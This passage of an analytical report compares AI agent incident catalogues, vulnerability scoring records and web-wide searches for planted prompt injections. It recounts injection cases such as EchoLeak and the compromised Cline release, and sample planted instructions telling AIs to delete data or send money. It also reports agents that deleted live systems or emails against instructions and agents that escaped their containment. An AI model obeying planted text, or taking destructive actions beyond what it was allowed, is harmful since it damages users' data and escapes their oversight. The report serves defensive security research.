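Two cases from 2025 involve data that was already exposed when researchers found it. One appears to be Lasso's discovery of private GitHub code in Copilot. Lasso (2025) named IBM, Google, PayPal and Microsoft among the affected companies, and a copy of its findings in the AI Incident Database lists more than 300 exposed tokens, keys and other secrets. The other is probably the discovery of 11,908 working credentials in Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Truffle Security's *Research finds 12,000 live API keys and passwords in DeepSeek's training data* describes how the company helped vendors revoke or replace several thousand keys. The Registry counts both cases as harmful but does not mention an attacker in its reasons.

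The 16 users whose machines ran a researcher's code in 2026 had probably installed the Moltbot skill that Jamieson O'Reilly used to show people a joke message. According to 404 Media's *Silicon Valley's Favorite New AI Agent Has Serious Security Flaws*, the skill was named "What Would Elon Do" and promised to help people make decisions like Elon Musk.

The fifth case, the package released with an exposed token, involved a hostile attacker. The package was probably the coding tool Cline. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays a company blog's report that developers downloaded the unauthorized version about 4,000 times. The Registry lists the case as a responsible disclosure, so anyone who looks for real attacks only among events in the wild would miss it.

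Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* states a rule on its front page that a researcher who shows that harm is possible never counts as having caused it. The five cases fit that rule because each affected someone outside the test. But the yes-or-no harm field does not distinguish a joke message on 16 computers from a hijacked release of a popular tool.

### How a few publishers shape the Registry's totals

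Of the 336 records in which a generative agent acted, 24% involved realized harm. Treating every record as independent gives an uncertainty range of 20–29%. But one research website can supply dozens of records of the same type, so Kumar and colleagues repeated the calculation by randomly resampling whole websites instead of single records, which widened the range to 15–38%.

Kumar and colleagues also tested how much the share of records with realized harm depends on the largest publishers. Embrace The Red, an independent security research site, is the largest and supplied 75 of the 336 records. None of those 75 involved realized harm, so removing them raises the share to 31%. Removing the ten largest publishers leaves 166 records, of which 67 (40%) involved realized harm. Kumar and colleagues do not offer 40% as a corrected estimate, because the remaining records are no more representative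 than the full set. But one productive group of researchers can lower the share of harmful incidents without any agent becoming safer.

Comparisons between types of agent have the same weakness. Realized harm appeared in 8% of the records about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. This gap is not strong evidence that autonomy is dangerous, because 76 of the 83 assistant records came from disclosures and demonstrations, while more than half of the records on fully autonomous agents came from the field.

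In a separate calculation on the full catalogue, Kumar and colleagues gave every type of agent the same mix of disclosures, demonstrations, attacks and failures. Most of the apparent difference between the types then disappeared, with shares of 42% for assistants, 41% for agents that need a person's approval, 34% for semi-autonomous agents and 45% for fully autonomous ones. This does not establish that autonomy is harmless, because some of the groups contain only one or two field events and people use the agents for different things.

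### How ROGUE-AI checks and sorts its reports

Wang and colleagues count an event as an agent incident if an agent's action through a tool caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal against a victim. They include demonstrations on products that customers can use but exclude those on research prototypes. The event must have been first reported between January 2025 and October 2026.

AI agents did most of the collecting and checking. They found 253 incidents over six rounds of web searches. Another agent then compared each record with the most detailed source it could open, such as a company's own investigation or the victim's account. It confirmed 168 incidents as first recorded and 76 after correcting a detail, usually a number, a date or the name of a model. Two records contradicted their sources and seven remained unconfirmed, which left 244 verified incidents.

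One of the two contradicted reports claimed that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show. The broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. Under the Registry's evidence rule, a press article about the deletion could have supported a medium-confidence record, because the rule requires a quotation from a source but doesn't require checking it against the company's findings. The 76 corrections suggest that first accounts of agent incidents often contain errors of detail.

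Wang and colleagues then kept an incident only if the agent chose the action that caused the harm and they could reproduce the incident without training a model. They excluded failures of a vendor's own infrastructure and cases where a malicious owner told the agent to do harm. This left 199 eligible incidents.

| Evidence | Incidents | With an attacker | Caused by prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
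| Harm in the wild | 72 | 10 | 2 |
| Demonstration on a shipped product | 89 | 88 | 76 |
| Vendor evaluation (28) or attack campaign in a threat report (10) | 38 | 11 | 4 |
| Total | 199 | 109 | 82 |

Prompt injection accounts for 85% of the demonstrations but only 3% of the real-world harm. In the demonstrations, it led to disclosed data in 44 cases and unauthorized system changes in 27. The most common real-world harm is lost data, with 32 cases, followed by disclosed data and agents leaving the environments meant to contain them, with ten each.

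In 62 of the 72 harmful field incidents, nobody was attacking the agent. Typically, the agent was doing its task and missed an ordinary hazard. For instance, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code ran a command that removed the live systems of the online education site DataTalks.Club. An assistant built on the agent software OpenClaw condensed the earlier part of its session to save space and lost the user's instruction to suggest deletions but not make them. It then deleted more than 200 emails.

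The labels behind these figures come mostly from language models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each labeled the incidents from summaries, and GPT-5.6-luna settled the 134 incidents on which they disagreed. Agreement between the first two models ranged from 0.65 to 0.88 depending on the question, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A human author read 30 randomly chosen incidents and agreed with the final labels for attacker and cause in all of them.

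Wang and colleagues also asked GPT-5.6-luna to label the 72 field incidents again without seeing the existing labels. Its answer on whether there was an attacker matched the existing label for 66 of them. Even if all six disputed cases had an attacker that the first labels missed, 56 of the 72 would still have none. This check is weaker than it looks because GPT-5.6-luna had already settled disputes in the original labeling. All three models also come from companies whose products appear often in the catalogue, though nothing in the results points to favoritism.

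### What the rebuilt incidents add

The small number of harmful prompt injections could mean that current models resist them, few attackers try, or victims do not notice. Wang and colleagues' replications bear on how well the models resist. They rebuilt 96 incidents as 108 offline simulations, each with invented data and the usual tools for the job. For 106 of the simulations, they also built at least one control, usually a copy with only the suspected cause removed. In the Replit simulation, the agent's software tests run on the live database, while in the control they run on a temporary one.

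Five current models ran each simulation three times. They caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of control runs. The results varied considerably with the type of cause.

| Model | No attacker | Prompt injection | Malicious component |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 20% | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 0% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 22% | 62% |
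| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29% | 28% | 67% |

All five models caused harm more often without an attacker than under prompt injection, though for DeepSeek-V4-Flash the difference was one percentage point. But malicious components, such as add-ons with hidden functions, worked in about half of the runs or more. When Wang and colleagues pooled all types of attack, three of the five models caused slightly or moderately more harm with an attacker than without one.

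Twelve simulations rebuilt published prompt injection exploits, including EchoLeak, that targeted real products. The five models caused harm in only 2 of 180 runs. In later tests with adjusted simulations, the older model GPT-4.1-mini followed five of the eight exploits it faced. No model reproduced EchoLeak. Model improvements may therefore partly explain why prompt injection causes so little recorded harm. But the hostile text did not reach the model in more than a third of the logged runs, and an attacker could write new text for current models.

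These percentages measure how often an agent fails once someone has placed the hazard in its path, not how often it fails in everyday use. Wang and colleagues chose the simulations to cover many kinds of incident rather than to match how often users encounter each one.

### Why the catalogues disagree about attackers

The closest comparison is between the Registry's generative agents that acted and ROGUE-AI's incidents with harm in the wild.

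| Realized harm in the field | Agent Incident Registry | ROGUE-AI |
|---|---|---|
| With an attacker or misuse | 44 | 10 |
| With no attacker | 34 | 62 |

Part of the gap comes from how the two catalogues treat misuse. When a criminal uses an agent to break into someone else's systems, the agent does what its owner wants and the victim is a third party. Enkrypt AI includes misuse in its definition of events in the wild, so such a case can count among the Registry's 44. Wang and colleagues class it as "malicious operation" and exclude it. Kumar and colleagues do not publish how many of the 44 are misuse cases, so the size of this effect is unknown.

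ROGUE-AI also puts attack campaigns from threat reports in a separate category, even if some had victims. The Registry has no such category and would record a campaign as an event in the wild, with or without harm. ROGUE-AI lists ten campaigns, so counting all of them as harmful would raise its total for attackers to 20.

Malicious components make it harder to decide whether the agent did anything. If a user tells an agent to install an add-on and hostile code runs immediately, the model may have made no harmful decision of its own. Wang and colleagues require such a decision. They found 21 incidents caused by malicious or altered components. At most eight of these can be among the 72 field harms, because only ten of the 72 had an attacker and two of those ten were prompt injections.

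Kumar and colleagues define an agent's action more broadly, including cases in which the software automatically fetches a web address. Both groups had trouble deciding what counts as an agent's action. The Registry marks the agent's role as debatable in 113 of its 487 records, and the labels that different models gave ROGUE-AI's incidents matched least often on whether a decision by the agent had caused the harm.

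These rules do not explain the whole gap. Wang and colleagues dropped 45 verified incidents for all reasons combined. Counting all 45 and the ten campaigns as harmful attacks would give ROGUE-AI 65 harmful attacks and 62 failures with no attacker. That assumption is extreme, since some of the 45 were failures of a vendor's own systems. Even so, the two totals would be almost equal, while attacks clearly outnumber failures in the Registry, so the searches must also have found different events.

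That is likely because the two groups looked in different places. The Registry draws on vulnerability advisories, threat intelligence and reports of compromised software, which are mostly about attacks. ROGUE-AI's first searches covered one area of agent use at a time, and its sources for failures include social media posts by users and a bug report on GitHub.

The periods covered also matter, because the Registry runs from 2022 to 5 September 2026 and ROGUE-AI from 2025 into October 2026. ROGUE-AI's eligible incidents with no attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while those with an attacker rose only from 50 to 59. Some of the newest failures came too late for the Registry. In late September, for example, news broke that Australia was investigating an OpenAI agent's access to government health portals, an incident that Wang and colleagues include.

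Neither group matched its records against the other's, so nobody knows how much of the gap each cause explains. Failures with no attacker make up 44% of the harmful field events in this part of the Registry and 86% in ROGUE-AI, a substantial share under either set of rules. The finding that prompt injection causes very little of the harm in the field is less certain because it rests on ROGUE-AI alone. Kumar and colleagues do not publish how many harmful events involved prompt injection.

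Both catalogues also lack a denominator, the number of agents, users or runs exposed to a risk. ROGUE-AI's incidents involve Anthropic's products 53 times, OpenAI's 50 times and Microsoft's 11. Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to the size and openness of each company's user base, and the totals for Anthropic and OpenAI include incidents in their own evaluations. Neither catalogue has the data to show whether the sixfold rise in failures with no attacker came from agents becoming less reliable, or from people running many more of them and reporting failures more often.

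## What vulnerability records and vendors' statements establish

Most of the scores and labels in vulnerability advisories, one of the Registry's sources, don't measure whether attacks have happened, though they can look like evidence of them. Vendors often add that they have "no evidence of exploitation". How useful that statement is to a customer depends on whether anyone searched for attacks and whether the search could have found them.

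### What each record measures

A flaw in an AI agent can have five public records. The table shows what each one measures and what it contains for EchoLeak, based on GCVE's copy of the vulnerability record.

| Record | What it measures | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| CVE number | Whether a publicly known flaw exists | CVE-2025-32711 |
| CVSS base score | How easy and how damaging exploitation could be, from 0 to 10 | 9.3 from Microsoft, 7.5 from a US government database |
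| SSVC exploitation field | What evidence of attacks or attack code an analyst had on a given day | "None" on 14 June 2025 |
| EPSS score | The forecast chance of exploitation in the next 30 days | 7.2% on 16 November 2026 |
| CISA's exploited list | Whether CISA has reliable evidence of exploitation and a remedy exists | No listing in the record |

Among these, a CVE number provides the least information about attacks. CISA explains that a numbering authority reserves the number, then publishes a record with a description and at least one public reference. Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that AI security needs a separate system for reporting incidents, because the weaknesses of AI models are often well known but the details of how attackers exploit them are not.

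A CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) base score does not depend on whether anyone has exploited the vulnerability. Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database both rated EchoLeak as an attack that works over a network, needs no account or user action, and could expose highly sensitive data. Microsoft scored EchoLeak higher because it also judged that the attack could affect systems beyond the flawed component and let an attacker alter some data.

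GCVE's copy also includes optional ratings in which Microsoft called attack code "unproven" and recorded the availability of a fix. Under the CVSS formula, these ratings lower the score from a base of 9.3 to 8.1. Journalists mostly quote base scores, so readers usually see the higher number.

"None", "public PoC" and "active" are the possible values of the exploitation field in SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization), a method CISA developed with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute for deciding how urgently to act on a flaw. The field is the only part of EchoLeak's record that directly addresses attacks. CISA's analyst chose "none" three days after Aim Labs published its research. CISA updated its part of the record on 3 November 2026, but the decision still has its original date, so a reader could mistake a judgment from June 2025 for a current one.

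The EPSS (Exploit Prediction Scoring System) forecast for EchoLeak is higher than those for 94% of scored vulnerabilities. Taken literally, it means EchoLeak has about a one in 14 chance of being exploited within a month, although Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers 18 months earlier. Someone could still send the hostile email, but it cannot extract data unless the fix fails. EPSS forecasts are more useful for software that customers must update themselves, because old versions remain in use.

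A vulnerability can also have a high severity score but a low forecast likelihood of exploitation. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-48144* (2024) covers a prompt injection flaw in a chat application called Fusion Chat. Its CVSS score of 9.1 is close to EchoLeak's, and its exploitation field is also "none", but its EPSS forecast is only 0.54%.

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue has the strictest criteria. To be listed, a flaw needs a CVE number, evidence of active exploitation and a clear remedy, such as a vendor update. SecurityWeek reports that CISA adds flaws within 24 hours of receiving evidence from security vendors, researchers or partners, and that its analysts also search public sources every day. According to SC Media, the agency also buys threat intelligence, including detections from honeypots.

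A listing affects which flaws US federal agencies patch first. In June 2026, CISA (2026) issued a directive that prioritizes patches by whether a system is exposed, whether the flaw is on the list, whether attackers can automate the attack and how much control they would gain. EchoLeak has the highest ratings for automation and control, but an agency using Copilot would have had nothing to patch.

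### Agent software on the exploited list

By late 2026, CISA had listed several flaws in software for building and running AI agents. At least three were in Langflow, a visual tool for designing agent workflows. CISA added the first, CVE-2025-3248, on 5 May 2025. In SC Media's *Critical 9.8 Langflow RCE bug added to CISA vulnerability list*, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys said attackers had already used the flaw to install crypto-miners and reverse shells, which give an outsider remote control of a machine.

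CISA added another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-33017, to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog on 25 March 2026. SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list* reports that honeypots run by the security company Sysdig recorded attempts to exploit it less than a day after disclosure. ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026) reports that CISA had listed a third Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-9198, by early August.

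LiteLLM, a gateway that lets one application call models from many companies, has at least two entries in CISA's KEV catalog. Daily Security Review's *LiteLLM CVE-2026-42271 Added to CISA KEV* (2026) dates one to 8 June. CISA added the other on 2 September, along with a flaw in Kestra, a workflow automation platform, according to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026). The September LiteLLM flaw let an outsider with a made-up access token open an authenticated session and potentially reach the tools connected to it.

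These six flaws are ordinary software bugs, not prompt injections. Most are missing identity checks or places where a program runs code or commands supplied by an outsider. In CVE-2026-33017, for example, a public part of Langflow accepts data containing Python code and runs it without checking who sent it or isolating it from the rest of the system (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds a Langflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog*). An attacker can send code directly to the server without having to manipulate a language model.

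The vocabulary can hide this difference. The CVE record for EchoLeak describes the flaw as "AI command injection", while Expel, a security company, lists LiteLLM's CVE-2026-42271 as "command injection". In EchoLeak the injected material is ordinary language that changes what a model does, whereas in LiteLLM it is a command that the computer runs. Counting records that contain the word "injection" therefore combines two problems with different causes and fixes. Standard weakness codes do not reliably distinguish them either, since the records for EchoLeak and Fusion Chat put their prompt injections under two different codes for general injection flaws.

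CISA has also listed AI software that is not an agent. thenote.app's *U.S. CISA adds an MLflow flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog* covers a bug in MLflow, which developers use to manage machine-learning models. *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI agents helped attackers find a flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for annotating medical images. A search for news about agents and exploited vulnerabilities would return this case, although nobody had attacked an agent.

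The KEV list may include other AI products, but its entry rules make prompt injection in a hosted assistant unlikely to appear there. Some of these flaws never receive a CVE number. Honeypots and outside investigators can detect attacks on a Langflow server, which anyone can install, but can detect little of what happens inside Microsoft's or Google's services. When a vendor fixes a flaw on its own servers, customers have no update to install, so the flaw may not meet CISA's requirement for a remedy. The absence of prompt injection from the list would therefore be weak evidence that attackers are not using it.

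There is evidence of successful attacks, as well as attempts, on some of the listed agent tools. eSecurity Planet reports that in August 2026 Microsoft documented break-ins involving LiteLLM, Kestra and another AI tool, RAGFlow. The attackers collected passwords and keys, kept access to machines and mined cryptocurrency.

### How many known flaws attackers use

A reasonable benchmark for exploitation across all software is about one in a hundred newly published flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* counts 495 vulnerabilities with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the CVEs published in that period. The figure was 1.9% a year earlier. VulnCheck found about 200 flaws with evidence of exploitation within 31 days of publication, close to the figures for 2024 and 2025, while the number of published CVEs grew sharply, so the lower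 percentage doesn't mean that attackers became less active.

The 1.4% is a ratio between two groups that only partly overlap. Many of the 495 flaws came from earlier years, so the ratio is not the share of 2026 flaws that attackers will eventually use. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that the first evidence of exploitation appeared more than a month after publication for 304 of the 495 flaws (61%), including 148 for which it took more than a year. CISA made its decision on EchoLeak early, so it could not have considered anything found later.

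Counts of exploited flaws also vary by source. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* gives 239 exploited flaws for the same six months and 82 for CISA's list. VulnCheck's total is six times CISA's. Flashpoint's count equals 1.1% of the 21,667 disclosures the company collected, and CISA's equals 0.4%.

Far more flaws have exploit code than are known to have been attacked. Flashpoint found public or functional exploit code for 19% of the flaws it collected, about 17 times as many as it found under attack. For 2025, VulnCheck tracked exploits for 10,480 of that year's CVEs, but newly listed only about 420 CVEs from that year as exploited. Much of the growth in exploit code came from AI-generated proofs of concept, some of which did not work, so a label such as "exploit available" may not mean that an attack is possible.

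Expel tracks more than 1,250 CVEs from 50 vendors of AI tools and describes 4.2% of them as "confirmed exploited". This figure is not comparable with VulnCheck's because Expel's evidence includes proofs of concept and EPSS forecasts as well as actual attacks. Expel highlights three flaws in Anthropic's Claude products, and its evidence for one of them is a demonstration on GitHub.

Expel's table also lists exactly three flaws with exploit evidence for nine of its ten featured products, and the article discusses a "top three" for each of those nine. This suggests that Expel picked the most notable cases instead of counting all of them. Its 4.2% figure is three times VulnCheck's 1.4%, but it doesn't support the conclusion that attackers exploit AI tools three times as often as other software.

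AI-related percentages can also refer to flaws found with AI. VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities (1.3%) that researchers had found with AI tools. Those flaws can be in any kind of software, so the figure doesn't measure how often people attack agents.

### What "no evidence of exploitation" means

"No evidence of exploitation" can mean that investigators searched complete records and found nothing, or that nobody searched. Readers can judge the statement only if they know who searched which logs and what period those logs covered.

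Many people can look for exploitation of ordinary software. VulnCheck (2026) found that 118 sources were each the first to report exploitation of at least one flaw in 2025. An assistant such as Copilot runs on its vendor's servers, so the vendor is by far the best placed to detect exploitation. Customers can examine their own logs, but a researcher who finds a flaw usually cannot see whether someone else has already exploited it.

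Reports about agents attribute the phrase to different people. Microsoft made the statement about EchoLeak. The Hacker News reports that the researchers who found CoSnitch, a set of flaws in the consumer version of Copilot, saw no evidence of exploitation. Another Hacker News article describes how Or Yair, of the security company SafeBreach, used a hostile phone notification to manipulate Google's assistant Gemini. The article states that there is no evidence that anyone used the technique in the wild, but it doesn't name anyone who checked. Microsoft's statement is potentially the most informative of the three because the company could at least have searched its own servers.

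Microsoft automatically records Copilot activity for organizations that turn on auditing. But Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that the general log leaves out sensitive content so that administrators, or anyone who breaks into an administrator's account, can't read it there. This protects employees' privacy but makes prompt injection harder to find, because the clearest signs of an attack like EchoLeak are the wording of the email and the web address in Copilot's answer, which a basic activity log may not contain.

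In late 2026, attackers exploited flaws in Ivanti Connect Secure, a product for remote access to company networks. Help Net Security's *CISA to federal agencies* (2026) relays a warning that the attackers evaded Ivanti's integrity checker, a tool designed to detect break-ins, so a clean result did not rule out a compromise.

Log retention also limits what a search can find. CoSnitch's finders reported it in December 2025, and the patches arrived on 18 August 2026. If an organization kept its logs for 180 days, as Microsoft does with those it collects for other companies' AI applications, a search on the day of the patch would reach back only to February. It would miss the first weeks after the report and everything before it.

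### The Copilot flaw that left gaps in the log

The audit-log flaw that the AIID lists as Incident 1218 made such searches less reliable. Zack Korman came across it on 4 July 2025 while testing a feature that his company, Pistachio, was building on Microsoft's audit log. According to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, he could trigger it by asking Copilot to summarize a file without including a link to it.

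Korman first noticed the problem without trying to cause it, so ordinary users could have triggered it by accident. An employee leaving for a competitor could have used it deliberately to read company files without leaving a trace. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes the flaw more narrowly, as missing details in the audit events for files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document service. By either description, an investigator who searched the log for a particular file could miss Copilot's use of it.

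Microsoft told Korman on 2 August that it would release a full fix on 17 August and that he could publish the day after that. In a call on 14 August, it said it had no plans to disclose the flaw. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, the Zenity executive who spoke at Black Hat, had found and disclosed the same problem about a year earlier.

If Bargury's finding was the same flaw, the gap existed during the months in early 2025 when EchoLeak worked. Customers who searched their audit logs for signs of EchoLeak would then have had logs that could omit files Copilot had read. Microsoft may have relied on internal records without this gap. It is also unclear whether hostile text in an email could have triggered the gap as a user's request did. But a customer could not have determined from the audit log alone whether EchoLeak had been used against it.

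Microsoft's explanation for not assigning a CVE changed during the exchange. The company first told Korman that it issues CVEs "when customers need to take action to stay protected". EchoLeak did not fit that rule, because it received one although customers had nothing to install. After Korman pointed to Microsoft's published policy, the company said it had not assigned a CVE because it rated the flaw "important", not "critical". Korman accepts that this matches the policy for cloud services, but he thinks Microsoft should judge each flaw by its effects.

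Microsoft has continued to assign CVE numbers to some hosted flaws, including CVE-2026-24301 for CoSnitch. SafeBreach lists no CVE for the Gemini flaw. A count of CVEs in AI assistants therefore depends partly on each vendor's policy for assigning them. A company that numbers its cloud flaws will appear to have more of them than one that repairs the same flaws silently. The audit-log flaw would not be counted at all.

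### Putting a number on an absence of evidence

A short calculation shows how much a clean search should reassure anyone. Let p be the probability, before anyone searches, that attackers have used a flaw. Let d be the chance that a search would detect the exploitation if it had happened. Assuming that searches produce no false alarms, the probability of exploitation given that nobody saw any is:

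p(1−d) / (p(1−d) + 1−p)

The top of the fraction is the chance that exploitation happened and the search missed it. The bottom adds the chance that it never happened, since the search finds no evidence in either case. If attackers have used 50 of 1,000 flaws, p is 5%. Searches that detect 90% of exploitation would find 45 cases and miss five, which is about 0.5% of the 955 flaws with no evidence of exploitation. Searches that detect only 10% would miss 45 cases, or about 4.5% of the 995 flaws with no evidence.

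| Probability before the search (p) | After a clean search, d = 90% | d = 50% | d = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 2.6% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 11.1% | 18.4% |

These inputs are illustrative, because nobody has published estimates of p or d for flaws in AI agents. The table shows that a poor search barely changes the starting estimate. If nobody looked, d is zero and the estimate does not change. Exploitation can still be unlikely after a poor search, because it was unlikely to begin with. A vendor may therefore be right that no customer was harmed, even if its search provided little evidence for that.

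The period the logs cover and their quality both affect d, the chance that investigators would find an attack if one had occurred. Suppose the logs cover half the time a flaw was open, an attack was equally likely at any point in that time, and investigators would recognize 80% of the attacks in the logs. Then d is 40%, and finding no attack lowers a starting estimate of a 5% chance of exploitation only to 3.1%.

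A search that finds nothing is better evidence against a broad campaign than against one careful theft, because a broad campaign gives investigators more chances to notice an attack. If they have a 10% chance of noticing an attack on any one customer, and the chances are independent, they have an 88% chance of noticing at least one of 20 attacks. The extra chances don't help if the same gap in the logs hides every attack, as the audit-log flaw might have done.

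### Why vendors stay quiet and security firms publicize

Vendors often know more than they publish, and security firms often have something to sell. Both also have legitimate reasons for what they do.

Even when a vendor patches a flaw automatically and customers have nothing to install, they may need to investigate what happened before the fix. CISA's 2026 directive requires agencies, in some situations, to check whether an attacker compromised a system before the patch. Korman gives the example of healthcare organizations that rely on the audit log to meet US privacy rules. They cannot correct or explain an incomplete log if nobody tells them it is incomplete. A vendor can still argue that notices about automatic fixes distract customers from flaws that need their attention, which is a serious concern when tens of thousands of CVEs appear every six months.

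Vendors can also point out that publishing details of a flaw helps attackers, who may try it on anyone who has not updated. This is a good reason to wait for a fix, but a weaker reason to stay silent afterwards, especially if the vendor hosts the product and updates it for everyone at once. Some technical details could remain dangerous because other companies' agents may have similar weaknesses, but the vendor can leave those out and still tell customers which records were affected and for how long.

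Protecting its reputation is a less public-spirited reason for a vendor not to disclose flaws. If journalists and buyers treat every CVE as a failure, the company that discloses most will look the least safe. Buyers could reduce this pressure by asking whether a vendor publishes flaws in its hosted services before comparing totals. Staying silent also puts a vendor's reputation at risk, as Microsoft found when Korman published an article about both the flaw and the company's decision not to tell customers.

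Security firms argue that publicity gets problems fixed and informs people the vendor would not have told. The audit-log flaw partly supports them. By Korman's account, Microsoft had left the flaw open for about a year after Bargury's disclosure and did not plan to tell customers, who learned of it from Korman's article. Microsoft could fairly reply that it began changing Copilot's behavior within a week of Korman's private report, before he published anything. In this case, publicity explains how customers found out, but it is a weaker explanation for the fix.

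Publicity also brings in business. Pistachio sells security training and monitoring, Expel sells monitoring, and VulnCheck and Flashpoint sell information about exploited flaws. A firm gains attention when its discovery sounds like a real attack or its list is longer than the government's. But the incentive is not always to alarm readers. VulnCheck argued in its 2026 report that exploitation was much less dramatic than the headlines, and Expel presented its 4.2% as reassuring. A commercial motive is a reason to check what a firm counted as exploitation, even when its message is reassuring, as Expel's was.

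## Hostile instructions found on the open web

Anyone can search the public web for text aimed at AI agents, whereas only Microsoft can search its own servers for attacks on Copilot. In 2026, Google, two security companies and a group of academic researchers published the results of such web searches. Another group looked for hidden text in job applicants' résumés. Together they found thousands of real examples.

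Planted text causes harm only if an agent reads it and obeys it, and the resulting action hurts someone. The searches are good evidence that people are planting text, but none of the researchers identified an agent in ordinary use that had obeyed a planted instruction, or anyone harmed as a result.

### How many pages contain instructions for AI

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages, covering 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million sites. They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection and found 27,860 matches. Many came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted the matches by hand and in groups. They confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in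 124,000.

Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 instructions from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet, bringing the total to 15,387. They searched these services for injection phrases, so the additions can't be used to estimate how common injections are.

The total also depends heavily on what counts as one instruction. One site contained 1,262 instructions, all telling an AI to send its user to a particular web address. Another template appears 1,023 times across 1,018 sites, half of the sites in the study. A single operator or piece of software may have put it there, because almost the same number of sites use one unusual hidden field to address AI systems. Fifty-four templates account for 95% of the 15,387 instructions, so the number of people who decided to write one is probably much smaller.

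In April 2026, Google reported on a similar search of Common Crawl, whose monthly editions each contain 2–3 billion pages. Its researchers searched for common injection phrases, used the language model Gemini to judge the intent of each match, and then checked the results by hand. They found 32% more malicious instructions in February 2026 than in November 2025.

Google gives no totals, so the 32% rise could be from 25 instructions to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. It also does not say whether it adjusted for the size of each edition. If one edition had 2 billion pages and the next had 3 billion, the count would rise by half even if instructions were no more common.

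Many planted instructions are also old. Khodayari and colleagues looked up earlier copies of the pages where they had found instructions. Of the pages with a copy from a year before, 66% already contained an injection. This figure can't be used to check Google's trend, because the researchers started with pages that still had instructions in October 2025 and so missed pages whose owners had already removed the instructions.

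### What the instructions are for

In the Common Crawl sample, site operators wrote 81% of the instructions, and people posting comments or messages wrote only 2%. Most of the rest were in material that others had placed on a platform, such as job advertisements. The table shows the purposes that Khodayari and colleagues assigned to all 15,387 instructions. Some instructions had more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than 15,387.

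| Purpose | Instructions | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI from reusing content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the AI's task for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source, person or site | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain confidential data | 13 | 10 |

Most of the disruptive instructions are meant to produce nonsense, such as random numbers. Only 157, or 1% of the total, contain destructive commands, for example to delete files or a database. The main targets are programs that collect web content automatically. A site owner who tries to disrupt such a program may see this as protecting their own work, so calling every planted instruction an attack would exaggerate the number of attackers.

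Google found a similar mixture of pranks, search promotion, attempts to keep AI away and helpful guidance for AI summaries. One site had instructions meant to send AI visitors to a page that never finishes loading. A few instructions were meant to steal data, but the example Google published was a site owner's experiment. Google found little sign of the advanced data-theft techniques that security researchers had published in 2025.

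Security companies describe a greater threat. *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, describes instructions to buy running shoes, make a donation and send $5,000 through PayPal. Unit 42 also identified 22 techniques for hiding or phrasing the instructions. The instructions' most common aims were irrelevant output (28.6%), destroying data (14.2%) and getting past AI content moderation (9.5%).

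Unit 42 does not publish the number of cases behind these percentages, which could be nearly the same for 21 cases or 21,000. It also rates severity by what the attacker intended, because defenders have little information about which attacks succeed. Like a CVSS base score, the rating describes how bad a successful attack would be. A hidden line telling an AI to delete its database rates as "critical" even if no AI with access to a database has ever read it.

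Another security company, Forcepoint, published only ten examples of hostile instructions, which it found on live sites by searching for four common phrases. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* classifies them by intent, including fraud, data destruction and the theft of access keys.

Some of these instructions have more innocent explanations. The request for an access key comes with an instruction to the AI not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the hidden answer in a hacking contest, so the page may be a puzzle. Another instruction is labeled "AI funnies". Sewani interprets the label as cover in case someone inspects the code, but the instruction could equally be a joke.

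The searches also overlap. The $5,000 PayPal instruction appears in both Unit 42's and Forcepoint's lists. Forcepoint's example of an instruction that redirects users closely matches one that Khodayari and colleagues found 1,262 times on a single site, which is 8% of their total, so both may have counted the same site. Anyone who added up the published findings would count some sites two or three times.

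Sewani infers from similar wording on different sites that some of the people who wrote the instructions were using organized tools. Google mostly saw individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks. Khodayari and colleagues found extensive reuse of the same wording but no evidence of coordination. Copying a popular phrase from someone else's site would produce the same pattern, so similar wording is weak evidence of an organized campaign.

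### Whether models follow the planted text

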